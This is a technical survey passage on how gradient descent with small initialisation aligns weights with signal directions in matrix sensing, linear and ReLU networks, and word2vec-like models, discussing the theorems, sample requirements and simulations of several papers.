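Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, gave the first answer that covers random measurements. They used the restricted isometry property. Let 𝒜(Z) be the list of the m numbers ⟨Aᵢ, Z⟩/√m. The measurements have the restricted isometry property of rank s with constant δ if

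(1 − δ)‖Z‖² ≤ ‖𝒜(Z)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖Z‖²

for every matrix Z of rank at most s. With fewer than d(d + 1)/2 measurements, some nonzero matrix has 𝒜(Z) = 0, so the property can't hold for all matrices. It guarantees only that every such invisible matrix has a high rank. Two different matrices of rank r differ by a matrix of rank at most 2r, so if the property holds for rank 2r, no other matrix of rank r fits the data as M does. Gaussian measurements have the property with high probability once m is of order ds/δ².

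One step of gradient descent is now

U ← U + η 𝒜\*𝒜(M − UUᵀ) U,

where 𝒜\*𝒜(Z) = (1/m) Σ ⟨Aᵢ, Z⟩Aᵢ. This is the update of the common model with 𝒜\*𝒜 inserted. Restricted isometry implies that 𝒜\*𝒜(Z) is close to Z when Z has low rank. So while UUᵀ has nearly low rank, training stays close to the path it would take if M were fully known. On that path, small initial weights lead to nearly low-rank matrices, which keeps the approximation valid for the next step.

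Li and colleagues turned this argument into a proof for a square U that starts as α times an orthogonal matrix. If the condition number of M is fixed, the proof requires about dr² measurements, up to logarithmic factors. After roughly ln(d/α)/η steps, ‖UUᵀ − M‖² is at most of order α√d, and it stays that small for longer when α is smaller.

Early alignment with the signal requires the factorisation. The matrix 𝒜\*𝒜(M) has r large eigenvalues from the signal and many smaller ones from the randomness of the measurements. Gradient descent on the matrix entries adds all of these to the solution. With the factor U, each step multiplies the weights, so the components with small eigenvalues shrink exponentially relative to those with large ones.

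Li and colleagues also extended the result to quadratic networks, where each measurement matrix is xxᵀ. These matrices violate restricted isometry, so the extension needed a modified algorithm and more examples, about dr⁵.

### Gradient descent as a power method

Li and colleagues start from an orthogonal matrix, which spans the whole space, including the signal, and their proof has no separate alignment phase. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi add an alignment phase to the analysis. Their result covers any width k ≥ r and a random starting matrix whose entries have standard deviation α/√k.

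We write M = XXᵀ, where X has d rows and r columns. The squared singular values of X are the signal strengths, so σ_min(X)² is the weakest strength, λᵣ. Let ‖X‖ be the largest singular value of X and let κ = ‖X‖/σ_min(X), so the condition number of M is κ².

As in the common model, the UUᵀ term is negligible at first, which leaves

Uₜ ≈ (I + η𝒜\*𝒜(XXᵀ))ᵗ U₀.

This is the power method applied to the matrix 𝒜\*𝒜(XXᵀ) = (1/m) Σ yᵢAᵢ, which is computable from the data. Its leading eigenvectors are a standard starting point for other algorithms, called spectral initialisation. Gradient descent from small random weights finds approximately the same directions.

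The approximation error is at most a constant times α³(1 + ηλ)^(3t), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of 𝒜\*𝒜(XXᵀ) and the constant depends on the dimension and the width. The weights grow roughly as α(1 + ηλ)ᵗ, so the relative error is of order α²(1 + ηλ)^(2t). A smaller α therefore keeps the approximation valid for longer.

During this time, the subspace-iteration bound from the linear models applies, with 𝒜\*𝒜(XXᵀ) in place of M. The weights turn toward the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, which differ from the signal's because m is finite. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi bound the sine of the largest angle to the true signal by 56(ε + γ), where ε is the error in 𝒜\*𝒜(XXᵀ) relative to the weakest signal strength and γ is the remaining misalignment, which shrinks exponentially until the approximation breaks down.

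### Splitting the weights

After the alignment phase, the proof has to show that the signal grows to full size while the rest of U stays small. Let V hold an orthonormal basis of the signal directions. Among all combinations of the k columns of U, r perpendicular combinations carry the entire overlap with the signal, and the other k − r carry none. If W holds the coefficients of the first group and W⊥ those of the second, then

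U = UWWᵀ + UW⊥W⊥ᵀ.

The first term is the signal part, which has rank r. The second is the noise part, which is perpendicular to the signal. The column space of the signal part may still differ from the signal subspace, and θ denotes the largest angle between the two.

For k ≥ 2r, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi prove that at the end of the first phase, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in k,

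sin θ ≤ c/κ² and σ_min(UW) ≥ 2κ²‖UW⊥‖,

where c is a small constant and ‖UW⊥‖ is the largest singular value of the noise part. The first inequality is a lower bound on alignment that covers even the worst-learned direction. The second guarantees that the weakest signal combination is at least twice as large as the strongest noise combination.

In the second phase, the signal grows. Let s be the smallest singular value of VᵀU, which measures the signal direction that U has learned least. One step changes it to at least

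s · (1 + ¼ησ_min(X)² − ηs²).

While s is below σ_min(X)/√10, this factor is at least 1 + 0.15ησ_min(X)², so every signal direction grows exponentially. In the common model with small weights, the factor is about 1 + ησ_min(X)², so the guarantee allows much slower growth than is typical.

The noise part grows in one step at most by the factor

1 + 9η‖X‖² sin θ + 2η‖(𝒜\*𝒜 − I)(XXᵀ − UUᵀ)‖.

For the noise to grow more slowly than the weakest signal, sin θ must be small compared with σ_min(X)²/‖X‖², which is 1/κ². The first phase therefore has to reduce the angle to order 1/κ², not just below a fixed value. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi call the second phase saddle avoidance because the gradient can vanish at matrices U of rank below r, and the growth of all r signal directions moves U away from those points.

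The third phase refines the fit. Each step multiplies the error within the signal directions by at most 1 − ησ_min(X)²/200, apart from a contribution from the noise part. The tilt also disappears, although it is permanent with the noisy teacher. It disappears here because the measurements are exact and the distortion from having few of them acts on M − UUᵀ, which shrinks as the fit improves. In simulations, the angle to the true signal stopped falling during the second phase and went to zero in the third, while the angle to the leading eigenvectors of 𝒜\*𝒜(XXᵀ) rose again.

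### How width shortens alignment

For k ≥ 2r, the number of steps is at most a constant times 1/(ησ_min(X)²), multiplied by the sum of three terms:

| Phase | Term |
|---|---|
| Alignment | ln(2κ²√(d/min(k, d))) |
| Growth of the signal | ln(σ_min(X)/α) |
| Refinement | ln(max{1, κr/(min(k, d) − r)} · ‖X‖/α) |

The weakest signal determines the speed of all three phases. Only the other two terms contain α. The factor √(d/min(k, d)) reflects the smaller starting angle of wider models.

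For d = 200 and κ = 1, increasing the width from 10 to 200 lowers the alignment term from ln(2√20) ≈ 2.2 to ln 2 ≈ 0.7, which cuts the bound on the alignment phase by about two thirds. With r = 5, ‖X‖ = 1 and α = 1/(70d²) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, each of the other terms is 14.8, so the sum for the whole run falls by only 5%, from 31.9 to 30.4.

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi tested the theory with these values of d, r and α, five equally strong signals, 10,000 Gaussian measurements and η = ¼. The unknown matrix has 20,100 free entries, so the measurements alone do not determine it. The weights aligned with the leading eigenvectors of 𝒜\*𝒜(XXᵀ) within the first few steps, before the test error ‖UUᵀ − M‖ began to fall. Wider models aligned sooner, even beyond k = d, where the formula predicts no further gain. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi suggest that the initial matrix may be better conditioned at such widths.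 In a separate test with α = 10⁻³, widening U from 5 to 10 columns reduced the number of steps needed to reach a small test error, but widening it to 30 made little further difference.

The starting scale α had a far larger effect. At width 180 and α = 10⁻³, both training and test error dropped quickly and then declined slowly over 400,000 steps. At α = 0.5, which put training in the lazy regime, the training error fell exponentially to machine precision while the test error barely moved.

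### How demanding the conditions are

The theorem requires α to be at most a constant times the smaller of two expressions. For k ≥ 2r, the one that matters in the examples below is

‖X‖ · min(k, d)^(1/4) / (κ^(1/2)d^(3/4)) · (2κ²√(d/min(k, d)))^(−6κ²).

With d = 200, ‖X‖ = 1 and κ = 1, and ignoring the unknown constant, this requirement limits α to about 8 × 10⁻⁴ at width 180, close to the 10⁻³ that worked in simulation. At width 10 the limit is 7 × 10⁻⁸, although α = 10⁻³ worked there too. With κ = 2, which makes the weakest signal a quarter as strong as the strongest, the limit at width 180 falls to about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. All the simulations used κ = 1, so they don't show how small α must be when signal strengths differ.

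The exponent −6κ² comes from the proof's strategy. The power-method approximation has to hold until the weakest signal has aligned. The strongest signal grows κ² times as fast, so it must start small enough not to reach full size before then. Starting smaller adds little time. The bound on the final error is proportional to α^(21/16), so a start ten times smaller improves it about twentyfold and adds only 4.6 to the sum of the three terms.

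The angle bound is also loose. In the experiment, the error in 𝒜\*𝒜(XXᵀ) is about 0.45 times the signal strength, according to a standard random-matrix estimate. This makes the bound on the sine of the angle, 56(ε + γ), greater than 25. Since a sine never exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing. The formula for noisy symmetric matrices from the section on noisy teachers predicts a tilt of only about 13 degrees.

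The theorem also requires more measurements than minimising the nuclear norm does. It needs a restricted isometry constant of order 1/(κ⁴√r), which for Gaussian measurements means m of order dr²κ⁸. Minimising the nuclear norm recovers a matrix of rank r from order dr measurements, which is about the number of free parameters in the matrix. *A High-Dimensional Statistical Theory for Convex and Nonconvex Matrix Sensing* (2025) calls the factor r² pervasive in work on factorised gradient descent.

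Stöger and Zhu (2024), in *Non-convex matrix sensing*, found out where this factor comes from. Earlier proofs bounded the error of 𝒜\*𝒜 for all low-rank matrices at once. For Gaussian measurements, Stöger and Zhu prove that some matrix Z of rank at most r, with no singular value above 1, almost always has

‖𝒜\*𝒜(Z) − Z‖ ≥ (1/16)√(r²d/m).

A uniform bound can therefore be small only if m is much larger than r²d. But gradient descent doesn't visit every low-rank matrix. Stöger and Zhu compare it with auxiliary runs that are each independent of one part of the measurement matrices, and show that the path of gradient descent hardly depends on any one part. This reduces the required m to a constant times rd times the square of the condition number.

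Their theorem assumes that k = r and that training starts from the leading eigenvectors of 𝒜\*𝒜(M), so an eigenvalue computation provides the alignment before training begins. *Scaled Gradient Descent for Ill-Conditioned Low-Rank Matrix Recovery with Optimal Sampling Complexity* (2026) reaches the same sample size for a rescaled version of gradient descent whose number of steps doesn't depend on the condition number. It also relies on this spectral start and leaves small random starts to future work.

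### One rank at a time

From a small initialization, gradient descent in matrix sensing learns one rank at a time, as it does in the linear models. Earlier analyses covered only the first stage of this sequence, but in 2023 Jin, Li and colleagues analyzed all of it, up to the recovery of M, in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*. According to later work by Wei and colleagues, described below, the sequence also appears when U has fewer than r columns.

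Min and Vidal observe that proofs of this kind leave open how small the initialization must be and when to stop for a given rank. Their closed form, described with the linear models, gives both, but only when M is fully known and k ≥ d. For strengths of 1 and 0.5, it gave distinct stages once α was below about 10⁻³. For the same strengths with d = 200 and full width, the expression in Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's condition is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The two results guarantee different things, but the gap suggests that much of the required smallness comes from the method of proof. The closed form doesn't apply directly to sensing, because 𝒜\*𝒜 also distorts the UUᵀ term.

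### Separating direction from magnitude

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove the need for a tiny initialization by training directions and magnitudes separately (*On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing*). Their model is QSQᵀ, where Q has k orthonormal columns and S is a symmetric k × k matrix. Each step updates Q while keeping its columns orthonormal, then updates S by ordinary gradient descent.

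From a random Q, the error eventually falls exponentially to zero. Plain gradient descent with k > r can't do this in the symmetric model, as the lower bound of Xiong and colleagues shows. More width also shortens the first phase, which lasts at most a constant times

d⁴k⁴r²/(k − r)⁸

steps when all signals are equally strong. For d = 200 and r = 5, this expression is about 10⁹ at width 10 and 600 at width 100.

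The theorem improves the speed and the starting scale, but it requires far too many measurements to explain recovery from few. For Gaussian measurements and equally strong signals, the required number is of order d⁷k⁹r²/(k − r)¹². With d = 200 and r = 5, this exceeds 10¹⁰ at every width k, while 20,100 independent measurements would be enough to determine M by solving linear equations.

*Direction–Magnitude Decomposition for Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, makes the update of Q independent of S. The directions follow the gradient of ‖QQᵀ − M‖², a form of principal component analysis, so errors in the magnitudes can't slow alignment. The proof uses the matrix VᵀQ to track the principal angles between the learned directions and the signal. The bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the condition number, compared with the fourth power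 in the 2025 paper.

The training path again passes through one signal direction after another. This suggested a version of the method that uses a single column, extracts the strongest remaining direction, and repeats. This version needs clearly separated signal strengths, but it uses less memory and does not require knowing r. The theorems in this second paper assume M is fully known, and matrix sensing appears only in its experiments.

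### Two different factors

Many matrices of interest are not symmetric, so the model is FGᵀ, with separate factors F and G. *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (2023) extended the small-start theory to this case. According to Xiong and colleagues, it guarantees that stopping early gives an error that depends on the starting scale. They prove that for k > r the error goes to zero, with its square falling as e^(−cα²t) after an initial period, where c does not depend on α or t.

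This exponential rate comes from the imbalance FᵀF − GᵀG. When the imbalance is positive definite, the surplus directions keep shrinking even after they have become tiny. Using two factors can therefore speed up the late phase even when M is symmetric. But the imbalance is small when α is small, and at α = 10⁻³ the time scale is on the order of a million steps. Making the factors more unequal in a single step near the end removes the dependence on α. The proof requires restricted isometry for rank 2k + 1 with a constant of order 1/√(kr), so its sample requirement grows with the width, whereas Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's depends only on the true rank.

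A common alternative is to add a penalty, ⅛‖FᵀF − GᵀG‖², that keeps the factors balanced. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, show that with unlimited data, the penalty turns the loss into that of the common symmetric model for the stacked factors, so the slow late phase returns. Their bound on the error falls only as 1/t until it reaches a level set by the measurement noise, and they construct a noise-free example with unlimited data in which the error falls this slowly.

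*Efficient Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing from Noisy Measurements via Alternating Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2025) avoids this slowdown with noisy measurements by rescaling the gradients of the two factors in turn, and proves exponential convergence to a nearly optimal error. The theorem for the balanced penalty applies only if the initial factors' distance from a correct solution is at most a small multiple of the weakest signal strength, so it covers only the stage after the directions have aligned.

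## Alignment before the loss falls (from 2021)

In the matrix-sensing simulations above, the weights aligned with the leading directions before the test error began to fall. Atanasov and colleagues named this pattern silent alignment. They defined it through the neural tangent kernel so that it also covers nonlinear networks. Alignment is silent if the kernel's eigenvectors and the ratios of its eigenvalues settle while the kernel is still small and the loss has hardly changed. After that, the kernel grows only in overall scale.

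This has a consequence for the function that the network ends up computing. Under gradient flow, the vector e of errors on the training points obeys

de/dt = −K(t)e,

where K(t) is the kernel matrix at time t. In the silent phase K is tiny, so e barely moves. Afterwards K(t) = g(t)K∞, with a fixed matrix K∞ and a growing number g(t). The growth of g only speeds up the fit that the fixed kernel K∞ would produce anyway. A network whose outputs start near zero therefore ends at

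f(x) = k(x)ᵀK∞⁻¹y,

where k(x) lists the final kernel's values between x and the training points. This is ridge regression without the penalty. Atanasov and colleagues prove that the error of this formula is at most of the order of the early kernel's size times the length of the silent phase. So a network trained in the rich regime can still be equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, except that training has shaped the kernel first.

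### How the kernel turns

Take the two-layer linear network f(x) = aᵀWx with white inputs and the target λβ·x, where β is a unit vector and λ the signal strength. If the starting weights have scale α, then early in training

da/dt = λWβ, dW/dt = λaβᵀ,

up to terms of order α³. W changes only along β, and the vectors Wβ and a make each other grow as e^(λt). The kernel xᵀ(WᵀW + ‖a‖²I)x′ approaches a growing multiple of xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′. That takes a time of order 1/λ, whatever α is. The loss falls only once ‖a‖² comes close to λ, at a time of about (1/(2λ)) ln(λ/α²). A smaller α thus lengthens the silent phase without delaying the alignment.

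The time 1/λ contains no ln d, unlike the waiting times for a random start in the linear models above. This is because the kernel's leading eigenvector depends on how W's weight along β compares with its weight along any single other direction, and a random start makes these weights about equal. The share of W's total weight that lies along β depends on all the other directions combined, so the time it takes to become large still includes the ln d factor.

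The final kernel weights the signal direction β only twice as much as any other direction. For 1,000 whitened training points in at least as many dimensions, this raises kernel-target alignment from 0.032 to 0.063. With L weight matrices the factor is L instead of 2, so a ten-layer linear network would reach an alignment of 0.30 on the same data.

### Tests on images, and inputs that are not white

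Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel's alignment with the labels settled at around time 50, while the loss and the kernel's scale began to change only at around time 300. On test images, regression with the final kernel, but not the initial one, closely matched the network's predictions. A network of width 100 behaved similarly on two classes of CIFAR-10. The researchers also trained a Wide-ResNet (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images, using Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Again, the kernel finished aligning before it started to grow.

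In nonlinear networks whose output scales as the L-th power of the weights, such as ReLU networks without biases, the features initially change faster than the loss, in relative terms, by a factor of order α^(−L). This faster change is necessary for silent alignment but not sufficient, because the features may keep changing direction after the loss begins to fall.

That happens when the inputs are not white. With input covariance Σ, the early gradient of W is proportional to aβᵀΣ, so the weights first turn toward Σβ, but they must end up along β to fit the target. For example, if the target depends equally on two input directions with variances 1 and 0.1, Σβ lies 39 degrees from β, and the weights have to turn through those 39 degrees while the loss is falling.

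To measure the effect, Atanasov and colleagues whitened 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to varying degrees. The more they whitened the images, the sooner the alignment settled and the better the final kernel reproduced the trained ReLU network's outputs. With unwhitened images, the alignment kept changing while the loss fell, but the final kernel still predicted the outputs much better than the initial kernel did.

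Unequal signal strengths cause trouble as well. If a network has several outputs, the weakest signal must align before the network fits the strongest, which requires

1/λ_min ≪ (1/λ_max) ln(λ_max/α²).

For strengths of 10 and 1, α² must be well below 5 × 10⁻⁴. For strengths of 100 and 1, it must be well below 4 × 10⁻⁴², which is far smaller than in any practical initialisation.

In linear networks with L ≥ 3 weight matrices, the alignment and fitting phases no longer have separate timescales. Both take a time of order α^(−(L−2)), although alignment still came first in the simulations. The formulas for these deeper networks also assume that neighbouring layers start out balanced, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) measured larger networks and found that neighbouring layers did not match at the start. A weak match in their top singular directions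 appeared soon after training began, and then faded.

### A target with very many directions

Atanasov and colleagues chose transparency over rigour in their derivation, which mostly concerns a single direction. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin and colleagues prove exact limits for a target whose rank grows in proportion to the dimension.

The network is the UVᵀx of the opening section, with d white inputs and m hidden units, and C is again the average of yxᵀ. The number of hidden units, the number of outputs and the rank of C all grow in proportion to d, with m < d. The nonzero singular values of C fill a continuous range bounded away from zero. Training again starts from U = 0 and V = √(2ρ)R, where R has random orthonormal columns, so ρ sets the size of the starting Gram matrix VVᵀ.

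From this start, VᵀV − UᵀU remains equal to 2ρI throughout gradient flow. It follows that the singular vectors of the prediction UVᵀ are eigenvectors of UUᵀ and VVᵀ, and the two Gram matrices tell us everything about the learned directions. Oja flow gives them in closed form at all times. For small ρ and a fixed time t, there is a shorter route. The cubic terms are negligible, which leaves

dU/dt = CV, dV/dt = CᵀU.

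Along a direction with singular value σ, the solution multiplies the starting value of V by sinh(σt) to give U, and by cosh(σt) to give the new V. Therefore

UUᵀ ≈ 2ρ sinh(tC) RRᵀ sinh(tC)ᵀ,

VVᵀ ≈ 2ρ cosh(t|C|) RRᵀ cosh(t|C|),

where |C| is the square root of CᵀC, and sinh and cosh act on the singular values. The scale ρ appears only as a factor in front. The eigenvectors at time t are thus the same for every small ρ, while the prediction is of order ρ and the loss stays at its starting value.

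### The first clock: directions

Martin and colleagues measure the distance between two projections. Let P project onto the input directions that the prediction uses at time t, and Q onto those it uses at the end of training. If both have rank r, then

‖P − Q‖² = 2r − 2Tr(PQ),

so the average squared cosine between the two subspaces is 1 − ‖P − Q‖²/(2r). Any upper bound on the distance therefore becomes a lower bound on average alignment. An exact limit for the distance gives the exact alignment in the same way.

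For large d and small ρ, their formula can be rewritten as a statement about single directions. An input direction with singular value σ has the share

B cosh²(σt) / (1 + B cosh²(σt))

of its squared length inside the column space of V. The number B changes with time so that the shares of all d input directions add up to m, because V has only m columns. At the start every share is m/d. Strong directions then displace weak ones, and the average share over the selected signal directions, which is the alignment, rises steadily.

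Alignment takes a time of order one here, rather than order ln d, because the average squared cosine starts at m/d. For a network with 500 inputs and 375 hidden units, it is 0.75 before training. The output side can align even faster. Because U starts at zero, its first update is proportional to CV, whose columns all lie in the output directions of C. If m exceeds the rank of C, U spans all of these directions after this update.

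How fast the alignment approaches 1 depends on the singular values of the directions that compete with the signal. If m exceeds the rank of C, the network can represent all the signal directions, and the only competing directions have singular value zero. The misalignment then shrinks as e^(−2x₀t) times a power of t, where x₀ is the smallest nonzero singular value.

If m is below the rank, the network can keep only the m strongest directions, and the cutoff x\* falls in the middle of a continuous spectrum. At late times the share of a direction becomes

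1 / (1 + e^(−2t(σ − x\*))).

Directions within about 1/t of the cutoff are still undecided at time t. Their number is proportional to 1/t, and so is the misalignment.

To illustrate the difference, let d = 500, with as many outputs as inputs, and let the nonzero singular values be spread evenly between 0.35 and 2.

| Hidden units | Rank of C | Alignment at start | At time 5 | At time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
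| 375 | 275 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 275 | 450 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The narrower network, with the target of higher rank, reaches 0.99 only at about time 34.

These values are for a whole subspace. A further theorem compares the k strongest directions of the prediction with the k strongest of C, when k is also a fixed fraction of d. If the spectrum of C has a gap of width ε just below the k-th singular value, the squared distance between the two sets of directions, divided by d, is at most of order e^(−2εt). Without a gap, it is at most of order 1/t. Translated as before, the 1/t bound guarantees an alignment of at least 1 − c/t, but the theorem does not give the constant c, so we know how fast the guarantee improves but not its value at any particular time.

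Dividing by d also hides the worst direction. By the formula above, a direction right at the cutoff stays half outside the learned subspace however long the alignment phase lasts, yet the average approaches 1. Martin and colleagues have a stronger result for a fixed finite dimension. They bound the undivided squared distance by a multiple of e^(−2(σₖ − σₖ₊₁)t). This distance is twice the sum of the squared sines of all the principal angles, so the bound also limits the largest angle.

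Both rates can apply to the same network. In the second row of the table, 450 singular values lie within a range of 1.65, so neighbours are about 0.004 apart. With gaps this small, the exponential bound becomes useful only after more than a hundred units of time. Until then, the 1/t law describes the progress.

### The second clock: amplitudes

While the directions settle, the prediction's amplitude along a direction with singular value σ grows roughly as ρe^(2σt). It becomes visible when this reaches order one, at

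t = ln(1/ρ) / (2σ).

If we measure time in units of ln(1/ρ), so that t = s·ln(1/ρ), the network at time s has learned only the singular values above 1/(2s). For ρ = 10⁻⁸, ln(1/ρ) is 18.4, so a signal of strength 1 appears near t = 9.2 and one of strength 0.5 near t = 18.4. Reducing ρ to 10⁻¹⁶ doubles both times but does not change when the directions align.

When C has a few separate singular values, the loss falls in steps. Between steps, the prediction is C without its weaker terms, which is a saddle point of the loss. With a continuous spectrum, the steps merge into a front that moves down from the largest singular value, like the wave that Lampinen and Ganguli found for weights that start out aligned. The remaining loss is then half the sum of the squared singular values that the front has not yet passed, plus a part that no linear map could fit. Misaligned directions contribute nothing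 to the loss in the limit.

For the network with 375 hidden units in the table and ρ = 10⁻⁸, the front enters the spectrum at about time 4.6, when the average alignment is already about 0.99. Under the limiting formula, the loss is 42% of its starting value at time 6.1 and 12% at time 9.2. The weakest signals arrive at about time 26. In the narrower network, the alignment is about 0.93 when the loss starts to fall, and the front stops at the cutoff, near time 9.3.

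Early stopping also separates strong directions from weak ones more sharply in the factorised model than in ordinary linear regression. Gradient descent fits strong directions first in both, but in linear regression all directions progress gradually together, whereas in the factorised model each direction goes from missing to fully learned in a short transition. For a signal of strength σ, the rise from 10% to 90% of full size takes about 2.2/σ units of time.

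### Simulations and their conditions

Martin and colleagues checked the limits by running gradient descent at d = 500 with a step size of 0.001. They used 375 hidden units, a target of rank 275 and ten runs for each value of ρ. The alignment curves for different ρ fell onto the single predicted curve when plotted against t, and the loss curves fell onto theirs when plotted against t/ln(1/ρ). At ρ = 10⁻⁵, the distances followed the predicted exponential and 1/t laws, with small deviations that Martin and colleagues attribute to the finite dimension.

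For the 150 strongest directions, the curves first followed the limit for vanishing ρ, then left it as they converged to zero. They left it later when ρ was smaller. The simulations used ρ as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, far below any usual initialisation, to show the moving front clearly. The paper estimates that the finite step size shifts the times of learning by at most about 0.1%. It warns that with larger steps, a step-size schedule tuned only on the loss could disturb an alignment phase that is not visible in the loss.

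The theorems assume white inputs, two layers and the special initialisation, and they take the dimension to infinity before taking ρ to zero. Martin and colleagues note that the input covariance drops out of the linearised equations for the early phase, so they expect early alignment even without whitening. But that alignment would be with C. For the single-output target λβ·x and inputs with covariance Σ, C is λβᵀΣ, which points along Σβ, the direction that Atanasov and colleagues found to be temporary.

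C is computed from the training data, including its noise, so the theorems describe how the network fits that data. They don't yet establish how it performs on new data.

### Word vectors

A practical task leads to nearly the same equations. The algorithm word2vec gives every word a vector, and trains the vectors so that words which often occur near each other have large inner products. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced its loss by a fourth-order approximation around zero. They also chose a particular weighting of word pairs and used one set of vectors where word2vec has two. The loss then equals ‖WWᵀ − M‖², up to a constant factor and an added constant, where each row of W is a word's vector and

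Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. An entry is zero if the two words occur independently and −2 if they never occur together. This is the common model, with one dimension per word and far fewer columns than dimensions.

For small random weights, Karkada and colleagues derive silent alignment for every leading subspace that fits into W. The top k directions of W turn toward the top k eigenvectors of M while their singular values stay near their initial values. The singular values then grow one after another. Their derivation discards terms that vanish as the initial weights shrink to zero, and they leave a fully rigorous bound on those terms to future work.

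They trained vectors of length 200 for 10,000 words on 2 billion words and word fragments from Wikipedia. The singular values grew as predicted, even with random batches of data and with word2vec's usual, much larger starting weights. This match is indirect evidence for early alignment, because the predicted curves assume that the directions have already settled. In the original word2vec, the directions mixed slightly over time, but the growth curves were similar.

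On analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", word2vec scored 68.0%, the simplified model 65.1%, and a direct eigenvalue computation on M 66.3%. The best earlier choice of matrix reached 50.6%. The three strongest learned directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. The experiments did not cover models with two separate sets of vectors or models of state-of-the-art size.

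### ReLU neurons that all align

The averages above do not show whether some directions lag behind. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, prove a bound that covers every neuron of a nonlinear network. The target is λθ·x, where θ is a unit vector and the inputs x are Gaussian. A two-layer ReLU network without biases can represent this target with two neurons, one along θ and one along −θ, since max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z. With four or more neurons, the network can also fit the target exactly in infinitely many other ways, with neurons pointing in other directions, and stochastic gradient descent started at any of these fits would stay there.

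From a small initialization, gradient descent reaches the aligned fit instead. A ReLU neuron is active on only half of the inputs, but the average of (θ·x)x over that half is θ whichever direction the neuron points. While the network's output is negligible, gradient descent therefore pushes every neuron toward θ or −θ, depending on the sign of its output weight. The size of the output weight and the neuron's component along the target make each other grow, as a and Wβ do in the linear network, while the neuron's perpendicular component stays near its starting size.

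Let ε be the accuracy parameter, with starting weights whose contribution to the output is of order ε⁴. The theorem covers training of both layers on one example at a time from a fixed data set. With high probability, from the end of the alignment phase until the network fits the target, every neuron's angle to its direction is at most

Cε ln(1/ε),

where C is a constant. Its squared cosine is thus at least 1 − C²ε² ln²(1/ε). The error on new inputs ends at order λε, so in this case the guarantee extends beyond the training data.

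The number of steps is of order D² ln⁴(1/ε)/ε³, where D is slightly larger than the input dimension. For D = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4.5 × 10¹² multiplied by an unknown constant. The step size is correspondingly tiny because the proof averages out the randomness of single examples over long blocks of steps, during which the weights hardly move.

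## One large gradient step in a two-layer network (from 2022)

The guarantee for ReLU neurons in the last section covers trillions of tiny steps. A single gradient step can be much larger, and in 2022 theorists calculated its effect on the weights almost exactly. The network is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x),

with N hidden units, d independent standard Gaussian inputs and an activation σ that averages to zero. The weight vectors wᵢ start in random directions with length about 1, and the output weights aᵢ start at random values of size about 1/√N. The step changes only the wᵢ.

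### Why the first gradient is nearly rank one

For the squared error on n examples, the downhill direction for hidden unit i is

(aᵢ/√N) · (1/n) Σ (y − f(x)) σ′(wᵢ·x) x,

where the sum runs over the examples. At the start, the output f(x) is a sum of N small random terms and has size about 1/√N, so y − f(x) is almost equal to y. The slope σ′(wᵢ·x) varies between examples around an average value c. If we replace it by this average, the expression becomes

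(c aᵢ/√N) · q, with q = (1/n) Σ yx.

The vector q, the correlation of the inputs with the labels, is the same for every hidden unit. Only the factor aᵢ differs, so the units' gradients form a matrix of rank one.

Variation in the slopes adds a different noise vector to each unit's gradient. The total squared length of these vectors can be as large as that of the rank-one part, but it is spread over so many directions that no single direction dominates. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the largest singular value of this remainder is smaller than that of the whole gradient by a factor of order log²n/√n.

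To see where q points, split the target into a constant, a linear part b(v·x) with a unit vector v, and a nonlinear part that is uncorrelated with x. The average of yx over all possible data is then bv. With n examples, and labels scaled to have mean square 1, q has a squared length of about b² + d/n, where d/n comes from sampling noise. Its squared overlap with v is therefore

b²/(b² + d/n).

If half of the labels' mean square is linear (b² = 0.5) and n = 10d, the squared overlap is 0.83 in any dimension. For a random vector, it would average 1/d. The argument works only if c and b are nonzero, and b is nonzero only when the target's information exponent is 1.

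### A spike in the weights and in the kernel

Ba and colleagues let n, d and N grow together at fixed ratios, called the proportional limit. They multiply the gradient by η√N, so one step changes wᵢ to about wᵢ + ηcaᵢq. The weight matrix is now its random starting value plus a rank-one term of strength

s = ηc√(b² + d/n).

A singular value leaves the bulk if s exceeds (N/d)^(1/4). The squared overlap of its direction with v is then

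[b²/(b² + d/n)] · [1 − (N/d + s²)/(s²(1 + s²))],

and below the threshold it tends to zero. The second bracket has the same form as the input-side overlap in Lampinen and Ganguli's theory of noisy teachers, but the noise is now the network's own starting weights.

When the activation and target are both the error function erf, rescaled to have mean square 1, c² = b² = 0.914. With n = 4d and N = 2d, the spike appears once η exceeds 1.15, and at η = 2 the squared overlap is 0.57. Larger steps can raise it only to 0.79, the squared overlap of q itself, and exceeding that limit requires more data.

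This alignment is a property of the whole matrix, and the weight vectors of individual units barely change direction. In the example with d = 10,000 and N = 20,000, the share of the total weight that lies along v rises only from 0.0001 to 0.00027. The step adds about ηc²(q·x)/√N to the output, which here lowers the loss by only about 2%.

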